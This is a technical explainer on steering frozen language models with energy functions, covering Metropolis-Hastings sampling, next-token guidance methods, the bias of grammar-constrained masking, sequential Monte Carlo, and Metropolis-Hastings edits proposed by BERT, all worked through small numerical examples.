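# Steering frozen language models with energy functions and Metropolis-Hastings sampling

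## Background: energies over texts and the Metropolis-Hastings rule

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns probabilities to texts and can produce new ones. People often want output that differs from what the model would write by default, such as text that is more polite or closer in meaning to a source text. Developers can get it by training the model further on suitable examples, or by keeping the model's weights (the numbers set by training) fixed and changing only how they draw texts from it. A model whose weights are kept fixed is called frozen.

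Energy-based steering is a family of methods for controlling frozen models with an energy function, which gives each finished text a number that is low if the text fits the requirements and high if it does not. A random procedure then produces low-energy texts more often than high-energy ones. This procedure is usually the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, whose first version was used in 1953 to simulate interacting particles. For text, the algorithm starts from some text and repeatedly proposes a change, which it accepts or rejects by a fixed rule.

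The main attraction of this approach is that it can use existing models without further training. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) argue in *Mix and Match* that further training takes computation and a large body of text with the wanted attribute, which is often impractical to collect. An energy can instead use a classifier already trained for another purpose. In more recent work, *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same methods to reasoning. They draw from modified versions of a model's own distribution and get better answers to mathematics problems, with no outside judge of correctness.

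### Tokens, models and discriminators

Language models read and write tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. An autoregressive model writes left to right. It gives a probability for each possible next token from the tokens before it, and the probability m(x) of a whole text x is the product of these numbers along the way:

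m(x) = m(x₁) × m(x₂ | x₁) × m(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The last factor belongs to a special end-of-text token. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that without this token, the probabilities of all texts of all lengths would not sum to 1. Drawing a text from an autoregressive model is easy because the tokens can be drawn one at a time, each given the ones before it, until the end-of-text token appears.

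A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, so it is well suited to suggesting edits to a finished sentence. A discriminator is a classifier that scores how well a text shows a desired attribute, for example by estimating the probability that a film review is favourable.

### Adding energies multiplies probabilities

An energy function E fixes a target distribution, the distribution over texts that one wants to sample:

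p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Adding 1 to a text's energy divides its probability by about 2.7. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible texts, and it serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. On a finite set of texts, the energy can be any function that returns a number, such as a count of the words that differ from some original, and it need not come from a probability model.

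Conversely, every probability distribution has an energy, its negative logarithm. An autoregressive model m has energy E(x) = −log m(x), with Z = 1. Since exp(−(E₁ + E₂)) = exp(−E₁) × exp(−E₂), adding two energies is equivalent to multiplying their distributions and renormalising.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, named this combination a product of experts. For sentences, he imagined one expert ensuring that tenses agree, another ensuring that subject and verb agree in number, and a third favouring the usual order of adjectives. One factor near zero makes the whole product small, so a text has to score well with every expert. In a mixture, which averages the distributions instead, a high score from a single expert can be enough. Hinton also noted the drawback that it is hard to generate samples from a product.

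Mireshghallah and colleagues use a weighted sum, E(x) = α₁E₁(x) + α₂E₂(x) + …, in which the experts need not be probability models. To revise an existing sentence, they add a fluency score from BERT, the discriminator's −log p(attribute | x), the number of tokens that differ from the original, and a looser measure of difference in meaning.

As a toy example, suppose an autoregressive model can write only three sentences about a film, and a discriminator scores how favourable each one is.

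| Sentence | Model probability | Classifier score | Product | Energy | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The film lasts two hours | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| B: The film is worth seeing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| C: The film is a marvel | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 2.35 | 0.15 |

The energy of sentence A is −log 0.6 − log 0.5 = 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20. The three products sum to Z = 0.635, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Steering moves probability from A to B and C, but A is still the most likely sentence because the model gave it a much higher probability than the others before steering.

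If the classifier's score is the true probability that a text is favourable, then by Bayes' rule this target is the model's own distribution conditioned on the text being favourable. With several attributes, this interpretation also requires the attributes to be independent given the text, as Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

With weights other than 1, this reading no longer holds, but the weights allow control over how strongly each component affects the target. Doubling the discriminator's weight squares its scores and changes the target probabilities to 0.35, 0.44 and 0.21, making B the most probable. At a weight of 10, they are 0.01, 0.35 and 0.65. Dai and Du describe each weight as an inverse temperature, which sharpens or flattens the component it multiplies. They add that separately trained energies share no common scale. The theory therefore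 doesn't determine the right weight, and whoever runs the sampler has to choose one.

### Why the target resists left-to-right sampling

Z takes one line of addition with three sentences, but for real texts the sum is too long to compute. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) multiplies a frozen language model's probabilities by exp(−E), where E is a learned energy. Its experiments generate 40 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,096, so the sum has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

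One might hope to get round Z by drawing one token after another, as with an ordinary autoregressive model. But that requires the next-token probabilities of the target, and these contain sums of the same kind. Write Z(u) for the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all texts x that begin with u. After the beginning u, the next token is a with probability

p(a | u) = Z(ua) / Z(u)

and both sums grow exponentially with the number of tokens still to come. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, make the same point: the next-token probabilities are effectively ratios of normalising constants, and equally intractable.

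For a language model multiplied by a classifier score, the formula takes a more telling form:

p(a | u) = m(a | u) × (average score of texts that begin with ua) / (average score of texts that begin with u)

The averages run over the model's own completions. In the toy case, with words as tokens, the model gives "lasts" probability 0.6 after "The film". The average score over all completions of "The film" is 0.635, and the only completion of "The film lasts" scores 0.5. Under the target, the probability of "lasts" is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.635, or 0.47. The right correction for a single word depends on every ending that could follow it, and a classifier that scores only finished texts does not provide that correction.

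A general shortcut for computing the normalising constant is also unlikely. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) consider one of the simplest requirements on a whole text, that it have a given length. Texts of that length keep the energy −log m(x), and all others get infinite energy. They prove that even in this case, computing the constant exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

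The proof turns a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables into an autoregressive model. The model writes n random bits, which assign a value to each variable. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text there; otherwise, it adds a filler token first. The total probability of texts with exactly n + 1 tokens, counting the end token, is therefore the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing that probability would be enough to count the satisfying assignments.

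This is a worst-case result about exact answers, using a model built for the purpose. It does not rule out good approximations on ordinary prose, and some requirements remain easy to meet. For example, one can fix the opening words of a text by starting generation from them. Pachet and Roy also observe that a model with a small, bounded memory, such as a finite-state Markov model, would avoid the difficulty because dynamic programming can then compute the sums. The next-token probabilities of a general autoregressive model, however, may depend on all the preceding text.

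Rejection sampling is practical when the attribute is common. It draws sentences from the model and keeps each with probability equal to its classifier score, so the kept sentences follow the target distribution exactly. In the toy case, it rejects a little over a third of the sentences. If the average score were one in a million, it would reject nearly all of them.

### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

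Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a sequence of texts in which each depends only on the one before, designed so that in the long run every text appears in proportion to its target probability. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, compares this to visiting a museum during a blackout with a small torch, which cannot light a whole painting at once but can be moved along until every part has been seen.

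*Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 1953) gave the first rule of this kind. The program moved one particle a small random distance and computed the change in energy, ΔE. If the move lowered the energy, the program kept it. If the move raised the energy, the program kept it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, and otherwise put the particle back. After a rejection, the program counted the old state again in the averages, because otherwise states that are hard to leave would seem rarer than they are.

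That rule relies on a symmetric proposal, one that suggests y from x as often as x from y. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, extended it to other proposals. Let q(y | x) be the probability of proposing text y when the current text is x. The chain then moves to y with the acceptance probability

a(x → y) = min( 1, p(y) q(x | y) / [ p(x) q(y | x) ] )

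and otherwise stays at x. The target enters only through the ratio p(y)/p(x). Each of these two probabilities has the same Z underneath, so Z cancels and leaves exp(E(x) − E(y)). One step therefore needs the energies of two finished texts and the two proposal probabilities, and the energy function can be a black box. The q terms correct for lopsided suggestions: if the proposal offers y from x more readily than x from y, the rule accepts the move to y less readily.

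A short argument shows that the rule fits the target. For two different texts x and y, multiply the target probability of x by the chance of proposing y and the chance of accepting it:

p(x) q(y | x) a(x → y) = min( p(x) q(y | x), p(y) q(x | y) )

The right-hand side stays the same when x and y trade places, so the left-hand side must too:

p(x) q(y | x) a(x → y) = p(y) q(x | y) a(y → x)

The Metropolis-Hastings rule satisfies detailed balance, which means that under the target distribution, moves from text x to text y are as frequent as moves from y to x. Summing over all x shows that as much probability flows into each text y as flows out of it. So if the chain's current text is distributed according to the target, the next one will be too.

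On a finite set of texts, a chain that satisfies detailed balance converges to the target distribution from any start if it is also ergodic. Du and colleagues state ergodicity as the condition that, from any start, after enough steps, the chain has a nonzero chance of being at every text. Detailed balance alone is not enough, because a proposal that only swapped sentences A and B would satisfy it but never reach sentence C from either.

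In the toy example, the proposal picks one of the other two sentences with equal probability. This proposal is symmetric, so the acceptance probability depends only on the products from the table. From A, the chain accepts a move to C with probability 0.095/0.300, about 0.32. From C, it always accepts a move to A. The flow from A to C matches the flow from C to A, since 0.472 × 0.5 × 0.317 and 0.150 × 0.5 × 1 are both about 0.075. If the program instead rejected every rise in energy, it would reach A and stay there, so it would find the best-scoring sentence without sampling from the distribution.

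An asymmetric proposal shows why the q terms are needed. Suppose each proposal is drawn from the language model independently of the current sentence, so that q(y | x) = m(y). The model's probabilities then cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the classifier scores. The chain always accepts a move from A to C, and accepts the reverse with probability 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. Its long-run distribution is again 0.47, 0.38, 0.15. Omitting the q terms would give 0.69, 0.28, 0.04, because the model's probabilities would count twice, once in the proposal and once in the energy. Each sentence would still look normal, but sentence C would make up 4% of the output instead of 15%.

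### Mixing, and what else can go wrong

Mixing is how quickly the distribution of a chain's current text stops depending on the starting text and approaches the target distribution. Du and colleagues measure it by the mixing time, the smallest number of steps after which the distribution of the current text is within a chosen distance of the target, whatever the starting text. The toy chain with the symmetric proposal mixes almost at once. If it starts at C, the least likely sentence, its chances of being at A, B and C after three steps are 0.47, 0.38 and 0.14.

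A sampler for real texts raises three separate questions: whether its long-run distribution is the target, how fast it converges to that target, and whether the target is worth sampling from.

A sampler's long-run distribution can be determined by proof. Du and colleagues call a sampler faithful if its limiting distribution is the target, and they show that several published text samplers are not faithful. Running such a sampler longer does not fix the problem, as the example of the forgotten q terms shows.

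The convergence proof does not establish how quickly the chain converges. Metropolis and colleagues acknowledged this in 1953 and warned that very large moves are mostly rejected, while very small ones hardly change anything. Robert demonstrates the problem with a target distribution on the number line that has several separate peaks. With proposals up to 1 unit away, the chain rejected about half of them, and its 10,000 steps reproduced the target well. With proposals up to 0.1 away, it accepted more than nine in ten but explored only one peak, so a high acceptance rate can be a bad sign. With proposals up to 0.2 away, the sampled distribution still had the wrong shape after 100,000 steps.

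Both problems are worse for text. Replacing a word with a random entry from the vocabulary nearly always produces nonsense. If the model gave the old word a probability of 0.1 and gives the new one a probability of one in a million, the energy rises by about 11.5 from that word alone, and under a symmetric proposal the chance of acceptance is around one in 100,000. Good sentences also tend to lie far apart. To get from "The film is worth seeing" to "The film lasts two hours" one word at a time, a chain has to pass through something like "The film lasts worth seeing", which has a very high energy. Hastings warned of runs that remain near one peak of the distribution because a deep trough separates it from the others. Multiplying experts can make this worse because, as Dai and Du note, the texts that are probable under every expert may form a small region far from the most probable texts under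 each one.

Whether the target is worth reaching depends on the energy, which theorems about Markov chains cannot assess. If the classifier gives 0.95 to a sentence that no reader would call favourable, a faithful and fast-mixing chain will produce that sentence exactly as often as the mistaken score implies. An unfaithful sampler can even write better text than a faithful one if its errors happen to favour better sentences. Du and colleagues concede this, although the faithful samplers generally did better in their experiments. He and colleagues suggest that the exact form of the target may not matter in most language-model tasks. On their mathematics problems, best-of-N (drawing N independent texts and keeping the one with the best score, here the likelihood) did better than the Markov chain sampler they compared it with.

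## Guiding each next token with a discriminator

To steer an autoregressive model one token at a time, a program has to correct the model's own next-token probabilities for all the endings that could follow. Write m for the frozen model, u for the text so far, w for a candidate next token and h(uw) for the average score of the model's completions of uw:

p(w | u) ∝ m(w | u) × h(uw)

The sign ∝ means that the products need rescaling to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. If the score is 1 for texts that satisfy a constraint and 0 for all others, h(uw) is the probability that the finished text will satisfy it. The model computes the first factor in a single pass, but the second, the future score, is intractable in general.

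Stepwise guidance generates text left to right as usual but replaces h with an estimate. If the estimate takes little compute, guided generation takes only slightly more compute than unguided generation. A more accurate estimate makes the output follow the target more closely.

### Early estimates of the future score

Dathathri and colleagues introduced PPLM in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020). PPLM adjusts the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, instead of scoring candidate tokens one by one. Before each token, it applies a discriminator to the hidden states, calculates which direction of change would make the wanted attribute more probable, and shifts the states slightly that way. It repeats this a few times, and the model then computes its next-token probabilities from the shifted states. A penalty keeps the new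 probabilities near the old ones, since large shifts damage fluency. The weights stay fixed, but each token needs several extra passes through the model.

In *GeDi* (2020), Krause and colleagues used Bayes' rule instead of gradients. They trained a small second language model to write text of a named class, such as positive or negative. Let g(uw | c) be the probability that this model gives to the beginning uw when the class is c. If both classes are equally common, then

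P(positive | uw) = g(uw | positive) / [ g(uw | positive) + g(uw | negative) ]

One pass per class gives this number for every token in the vocabulary. The program multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by that token's number, usually after raising the number to a power to strengthen the effect.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier directly on unfinished text. It takes every beginning of each labelled training text, from the first token alone up to the whole text, and gives it the label of the whole. A beginning that leads to a formal text seven times in ten is therefore labelled "formal" seven times in ten, and a well-trained classifier outputs 0.7 for it. This output is the future score, provided that the training texts continue as the frozen model would continue them, a condition GeDi also depends on.

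DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two small language models: an expert trained on text with the attribute and an anti-expert trained on text without it. It adds the difference between their logits (log-probabilities before rescaling) to the frozen model's logits, which multiplies m(w | u) by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities for w. Even with perfect experts, this ratio is proportional to the odds of the attribute, while the exact formula uses its probability. Suppose one token has a 50% chance of leading to text with the attribute and another has a 95% chance. The exact formula favours the second token by a factor of 1.9, but the odds favour it by a factor of 19.

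In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal and colleagues trained a network, called a value function, to predict the average reward of the finished text from an unfinished one. They multiply m(w | u) by the exponential of this predicted reward. A target of the form m(x) × exp(reward) requires the average of the exponential instead, which can be very different. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 5 with equal chance, and another always leads to 2.5. The value function rates them equally, but the average of exp(reward) is about 75 for the first and 12 for the second. Mudgal and colleagues define their objective token by token, so they have a different target, and using the average reward is not an error by their own standard.

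### How a wrong future score distorts the output

Much can go wrong even in a small example. Suppose a text must satisfy a constraint, and the model can begin it with the token "a" or "b". The model assigns "a" a much higher probability, but few of its texts that begin with "a" satisfy the constraint.

| First token | Model probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Exact probability | Probability under masking |
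|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The exact column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.109. The last column shows the common practice of masking, which removes only the tokens after which no valid ending remains. Both "a" and "b" can still lead to a valid text, so masking doesn't change their probabilities. It then forces a valid ending in either case, so every text it produces satisfies the constraint, but 90% of them begin with "a" when only 8% should.

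Masking amounts to using a future score of 1 wherever the true score is above zero. A learned estimate can be more accurate and still make the token probabilities badly wrong, because they depend on the ratio between the scores. If a classifier estimated the chance after "a" at 0.05 instead of 0.01, an error of four percentage points, the share of texts beginning with "a" would rise from 8% to 31%. Small errors also build up over a long text. If guidance makes each of 100 tokens 5% too probable, the whole text becomes about 130 times too probable.

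Masking is widely used for programming languages and data formats. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the standard procedure. After each token, an incremental parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. This works with any autoregressive model whose next-token probabilities are accessible.

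Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion with a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its answers ended in 1. They then imposed a grammar that allows the string 00000 and every five-digit string beginning with 1. Under masking, only about 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

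The same thing happens in prose. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, had a model continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. Masking allowed the fragments "mortg" and "infl" because they were still short enough, but the model then had no natural way to finish either word within the limit.

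How much this matters depends on the task. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) generated test files for the SQLite database program, which should be valid and varied enough to exercise different parts of the code. Drawing more files with masking did not bring the output closer to the target distribution, and the files covered less of SQLite's code than those from a sampler that converges to the target. Rejection sampling would be exact, but only 2 of 500 unconstrained files were valid. There is weaker evidence that masking does serious harm on tasks with one right answer, such as translating a question into a database query.

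### Learning which beginnings lead to dead ends

Park and colleagues proposed a correction called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). It starts as plain masking, with a future score of 1 for every beginning that the grammar permits. As ASAp writes a text, it records how much of the model's probability the mask removes at each step. None of that probability can lead to a valid text, so ASAp subtracts it from the future scores of the beginnings that led to that step. It then uses the lowered scores to write the next text.

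In the example with "a" and "b", suppose the second token is enough to identify an invalid ending. After sampling its first text that begins with "a", the program can tell that 99% of the model's probability after "a" goes to invalid endings. It lowers the future score of "a" from 1 to 0.01, and the next text begins with "a" with the correct probability of 8%. With a real grammar, the lost probability is spread over many branches, and the program finds only the losses along the path of each text it samples. The scores never fall below their true values, and they converge to those values as the number of samples grows.

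Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that convergence to that limit can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the target than masked samples were. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can account for an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes the distortion to ASAp's continued use of constrained decoding to draw texts. The paper's own method, CARS, also records dead ends but draws each text by rejection sampling, so its output is exact at every stage, though it discards some attempts.

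A second approach replaces the language model with a simpler one when looking ahead. Ctrl-G and related methods train a hidden Markov model to approximate the language model's output. Because a hidden Markov model has bounded memory, these methods can compute the exact probability of a valid ending under it. The guidance is only as good as the approximation. Ctrl-G also requires the constraint to be expressed as a finite automaton, which excludes general programming-language grammars.

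In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use FUDGE's approach in a much smaller form. Their correction, SHIM, runs on top of an existing masking tool. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained texts from the language model and label every token by whether the finished text was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network then learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the current states of the parser and the lexer (the component that groups characters into words of the programming language). The masking tool already computes these states. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of each allowed token's predicted probability of validity to that token's logit. The mask still blocks every invalid token, even when the prediction is bad.

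Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. They measured the distance to the target with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Average seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

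SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it steered the model away from beginnings that force long endings. The figures for ASAp come from only 100 samples per grammar, well short of convergence, so they are a better guide to how much computation it needs than to its eventual accuracy. The divergences cover only valid texts that the model produced within 1,000 unconstrained attempts, so they leave out rare ones. Results on four database queries were mixed, and for one that joined two tables, plain masking came closer to the target than SHIM did.

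Masking is now ordinary infrastructure. Özgü and colleagues note that the serving engines SGLang and vLLM, which run language models for many users at once, include masking tools for structured output. The distortion also occurs in speculative decoding, a faster way of generating text in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis by Park and colleagues to this setting. For grammars, an estimate of the future score that takes little compute is now often good, because a parser's state compactly summarizes what may still follow, but there is no such summary for tone or politeness.

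### Sequential Monte Carlo steering

An alternative to a better estimate is to generate many texts with a poor one and correct the result. Sequential Monte Carlo does this while the texts are still unfinished. In the version by Lew and colleagues, the program keeps a set of partial texts, known as particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. It then repeats three operations:

1. Extend each partial text by a token, drawn from the model with or without a mask.
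2. Multiply the text's weight by a factor that corrects for the way the token was drawn and for any new evidence about the constraint.
3. Resample: draw a new set of partial texts in proportion to the weights, so that heavy ones appear several times and light ones tend to disappear, and make the weights equal again.

When the program draws tokens under a mask, the correcting factor is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The factor is near 1 when the mask removes little of the model's probability, and it falls toward 0 as the mask removes more. Lew and colleagues describe this as a form of hindsight, since the weight penalises a beginning after it has proved hard to continue.

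Of 1,000 partial texts in the example above, about 900 begin with "a" and 100 with "b", as under masking. At the second token, the model gives valid continuations a probability of 0.01 after "a" and 1 after "b". Weighting each text by this probability gives the "a" texts a total weight of 9 and the "b" texts 100, so the share of "a" is 9/109, or about 8%, which is the correct share.

The correction is less reliable with few particles. Among 10 partial texts, there is a 35% chance that none begins with "b", and weighting can't then add one that does. Averaged over many runs, a text drawn from the final set begins with "a" 39% of the time with 10 particles and 10% of the time with 50. The number of particles needed grows quickly as the proposal moves away from the target. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*,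 cite a result that this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the proposal and the target for importance sampling, which uses the same weights but never resamples.

After several rounds of resampling, all the surviving sequences may share the same few beginnings, and the program never revises a token it has written. Lew and colleagues use a resampling rule that avoids needless duplicates, and Loula and colleagues resample only when the weights have become uneven.

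The method also works for targets other than yes-or-no constraints. Lew and colleagues use it to sample from a product of experts over whole texts, which favors continuations that are probable under several prompts at once. Multiplying the experts' next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step, as in DExperts, gives a different distribution, because the rescaling discards information about how much the experts disagreed, which the weights restore. Work by He and colleagues gives the corresponding weights for products of two language models and for targets that include a reward.

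#### Twists as look-ahead

Weights help early in generation only if there is already evidence to base them on. A film review may turn favourable in its last sentence, and a discriminator that reads only finished reviews would leave all the weights equal until the end. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) therefore learn a twist function ψ that gives each unfinished text a provisional score. The best possible twist equals the future score h up to a constant.

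The advantage over plain guidance is that a wrong twist does not change the target. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the successive beginnings of a text x with T tokens. If the program draws tokens from the unmodified model, it multiplies the weight by the new twist divided by the old one at each step, and at the last step it uses the true score:

ψ(u₁) × ψ(u₂)/ψ(u₁) × … × score(x)/ψ(uₜ₋₁) = score(x), with t = T

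All the twists cancel, so the output approaches the target as the number of particles grows, even with a bad twist. But a bad twist makes the program copy unpromising beginnings and discard good ones, so it needs more particles. Zhao and colleagues also use the twist to choose tokens, drawing w in proportion to m(w | u) × ψ(uw). FUDGE chooses tokens the same way, but without weights to correct the errors.

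Loula and colleagues replaced learned twists, which need training for each new problem, with programs that can check an unfinished output. They divided these programs by speed. A grammar check is fast enough to apply to the whole vocabulary, so it goes into the mask. A slow check, such as running code, applies only to the token or line that the model generated, and changes the weight.

One task was to turn a description of how blocks should be stacked into a formal goal for a planning program. The slow check simulated a given plan and tested whether the result agreed with the goal written so far. With Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen model and 10 particles, accuracy was 6.3% for the model alone, 8.6% with masking and 41.9% with full sequential Monte Carlo. For database queries, where the slow check tested whether each column belonged to the right table, the corresponding accuracies were 53.1%,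 55.9% and 62.0%.

Much of the gain on the planning task came from the simulator, which supplies information missing from both the model and the grammar. Loula and colleagues found that correcting the bias of masking brought only modest improvements by itself, and none on the planning task. They suggest that the bias may be milder when a model writes formal code than when it writes prose. Resampling during generation helped on three of their four tasks, compared with applying the same weights to finished texts. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

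### Every energy has an autoregressive form

The future score also settles whether next-token prediction can represent a whole-text energy at all. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that it can, for texts up to a fixed maximum length. They construct a one-to-one correspondence between the two kinds of model. For a frozen model multiplied by a score, it gives each token the logit

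log m(w | u) + log h(uw)

which is the formula at the start of this section in logarithms. An ideal autoregressive model for the steered distribution therefore exists, and its next-token probabilities contain all the necessary look-ahead. In experiments with tiny artificial languages, where the normalising constant is computable, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss when trained on the same data.

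Converting an autoregressive model to an energy is easy. The number of operations is proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, about 2 million for 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. The reverse conversion requires the intractable sums over endings, so the theorem shows what a guidance method should compute but doesn't make it easier to compute.

Blondel and colleagues also bound the error from an approximate conversion. The KL divergence is at most twice the maximum length times the largest error in any logit. For texts of 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 10, which would allow the two distributions to differ by a factor of about 22,000 on a typical text. The real divergence may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little for long texts unless the logits are extremely accurate. The theorem also does not establish that a network of practical size can learn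 such accurate logits. The network would have to compute the effect of all possible endings from the beginning of the text alone, while an energy function can process the finished text in both directions.

Developers who are willing to change the weights can try to learn the conversion. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly rewards good texts and penalises departures from the original model. Blondel and colleagues note that the ideal solution is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward), the same kind of target as in energy-based steering. Training does the look-ahead computation in advance, but has to start again when the energy changes. With a frozen model, the sampler must do this computation for each new text, unless it avoids the future score by starting from a finished text and editing it.

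## One-token edits proposed by a masked language model

A sampler that edits finished texts does not need the future score, because it can compute the energy of each complete text. The smallest edit replaces one token. Gibbs sampling makes such edits by picking a position and drawing a new token from the target distribution's probabilities for that position, given all the other tokens. It is a special case of the Metropolis-Hastings rule in which the acceptance probability is always 1.

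To get those probabilities, however, a program has to compute the energy of the text with every possible token in the chosen position. BERT seems to offer a shortcut. It was trained to predict hidden tokens, so a single pass gives a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens that could fill a gap. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho (2019) proposed writing sentences by repeatedly masking a position and drawing a replacement from BERT. They interpreted BERT as a Markov random field, a model that defines one distribution over whole sentences by adding up scores for their parts, and its predictions as the conditional probabilities of that distribution.

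Cho withdrew the claim in a later blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*. The derivation had assumed that a token affects only the score at its own position, but BERT also uses that token when it scores every other position.

### Why BERT's predictions fit no single distribution

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, give a small example of what can go wrong. A text has two words, each either a or b. Given the second word, a model predicts with probability 0.99 that the first word matches it. Given the first word, it predicts a or b for the second with equal probability.

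No distribution over pairs of words satisfies both rules. The second rule makes *aa* and *ab* equally probable. But it also implies that the second word is *a* half the time, so the first rule makes *aa* 99 times as probable as *ab*. If the second word nearly determines the first, the first must also carry information about the second. BERT can still learn such a pair of rules, because nothing in its training forces its predictions at different positions to be consistent.

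*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the problem by counting. Specifying a distribution over texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes V^L − 1 independent numbers, and an autoregressive model supplies exactly that many. A masked model that predicts one hidden token at a time supplies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), which is almost L times as many when the vocabulary is large. In the two-word example, it supplies four numbers, although three are enough to specify the distribution.

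In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured the inconsistency in real models. They changed two words of a sentence, first in one order and then in the other, and added up the changes in log-probability along each route. Under a single distribution, the two totals must be equal, because both routes have the same starting and final sentences. In the two-word example, going from aa to bb by way of ba gives log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, while the route through ab gives +4.6. For five masked models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, the average gap was between 0.64 and 0.80, or a factor of about two in probability. The gap was larger for BERT-large than for BERT-base. For GPT-2, an autoregressive model, it was exactly 0.

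Plain resampling from inconsistent predictions, which Goyal and colleagues call degenerate Gibbs sampling, still converges, but the resulting distribution can depend on the order of the edits. Suppose the program updates the two words in turn. The words match 99% of the time if it reads off the text after each update of the first word, but 50% of the time if it does so after each update of the second. If it picks the position at random, they match 74.5% of the time. For real sentences, nobody can compute the probabilities in such a long-run distribution, so there is no energy to which a discriminator's score could be added.

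### Turning the predictions into proposals

Their repair is to choose an energy first and to use BERT's predictions only as proposals. They define two energies, both of which mask each position of a text in turn and score the original token there:

E_norm(x) = −[ log p(x₁ | rest) + log p(x₂ | rest) + … ]

E_raw(x) = −[ logit(x₁ | rest) + logit(x₂ | rest) + … ]

Here p is BERT's probability for the token, and the logit is the token's score before rescaling to a probability. Either energy defines a proper distribution over texts of a given length, whether or not BERT's predictions are consistent with one another. But BERT's prediction at a position is generally not the conditional probability under either energy, because a new token also changes the scores at all the other positions. An exact Gibbs step on a 20-token text would take 570,000 BERT evaluations, since the 19 other positions must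 be rescored for each of 30,000 candidates.

The Metropolis-Hastings rule avoids this by scoring a single candidate. If x′ is the text with the new token, the acceptance probability is

a(x → x′) = min( 1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) × p(old token | rest) / p(new token | rest) )

The probability of the old token is in the numerator because it is the probability of proposing the reverse edit. Both proposal probabilities come from the same BERT pass, since the masked text is the same in either direction. The rule requires only that the program can compute these two numbers, so it doesn't matter that BERT's predictions at different positions contradict one another. BERT also gives every token a nonzero probability, so the chain can eventually reach any text of the same length.

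In the two-word example, E_norm gives aa and bb a probability of 0.495 each, and ab and ba 0.005 each. From aa, the model proposes changing the second word half the time, but the chain accepts one in 99 of these proposals. The model rarely proposes changing the first word, and the chain always accepts that change. In the long run, the words now match 99% of the time, whatever the order of the edits.

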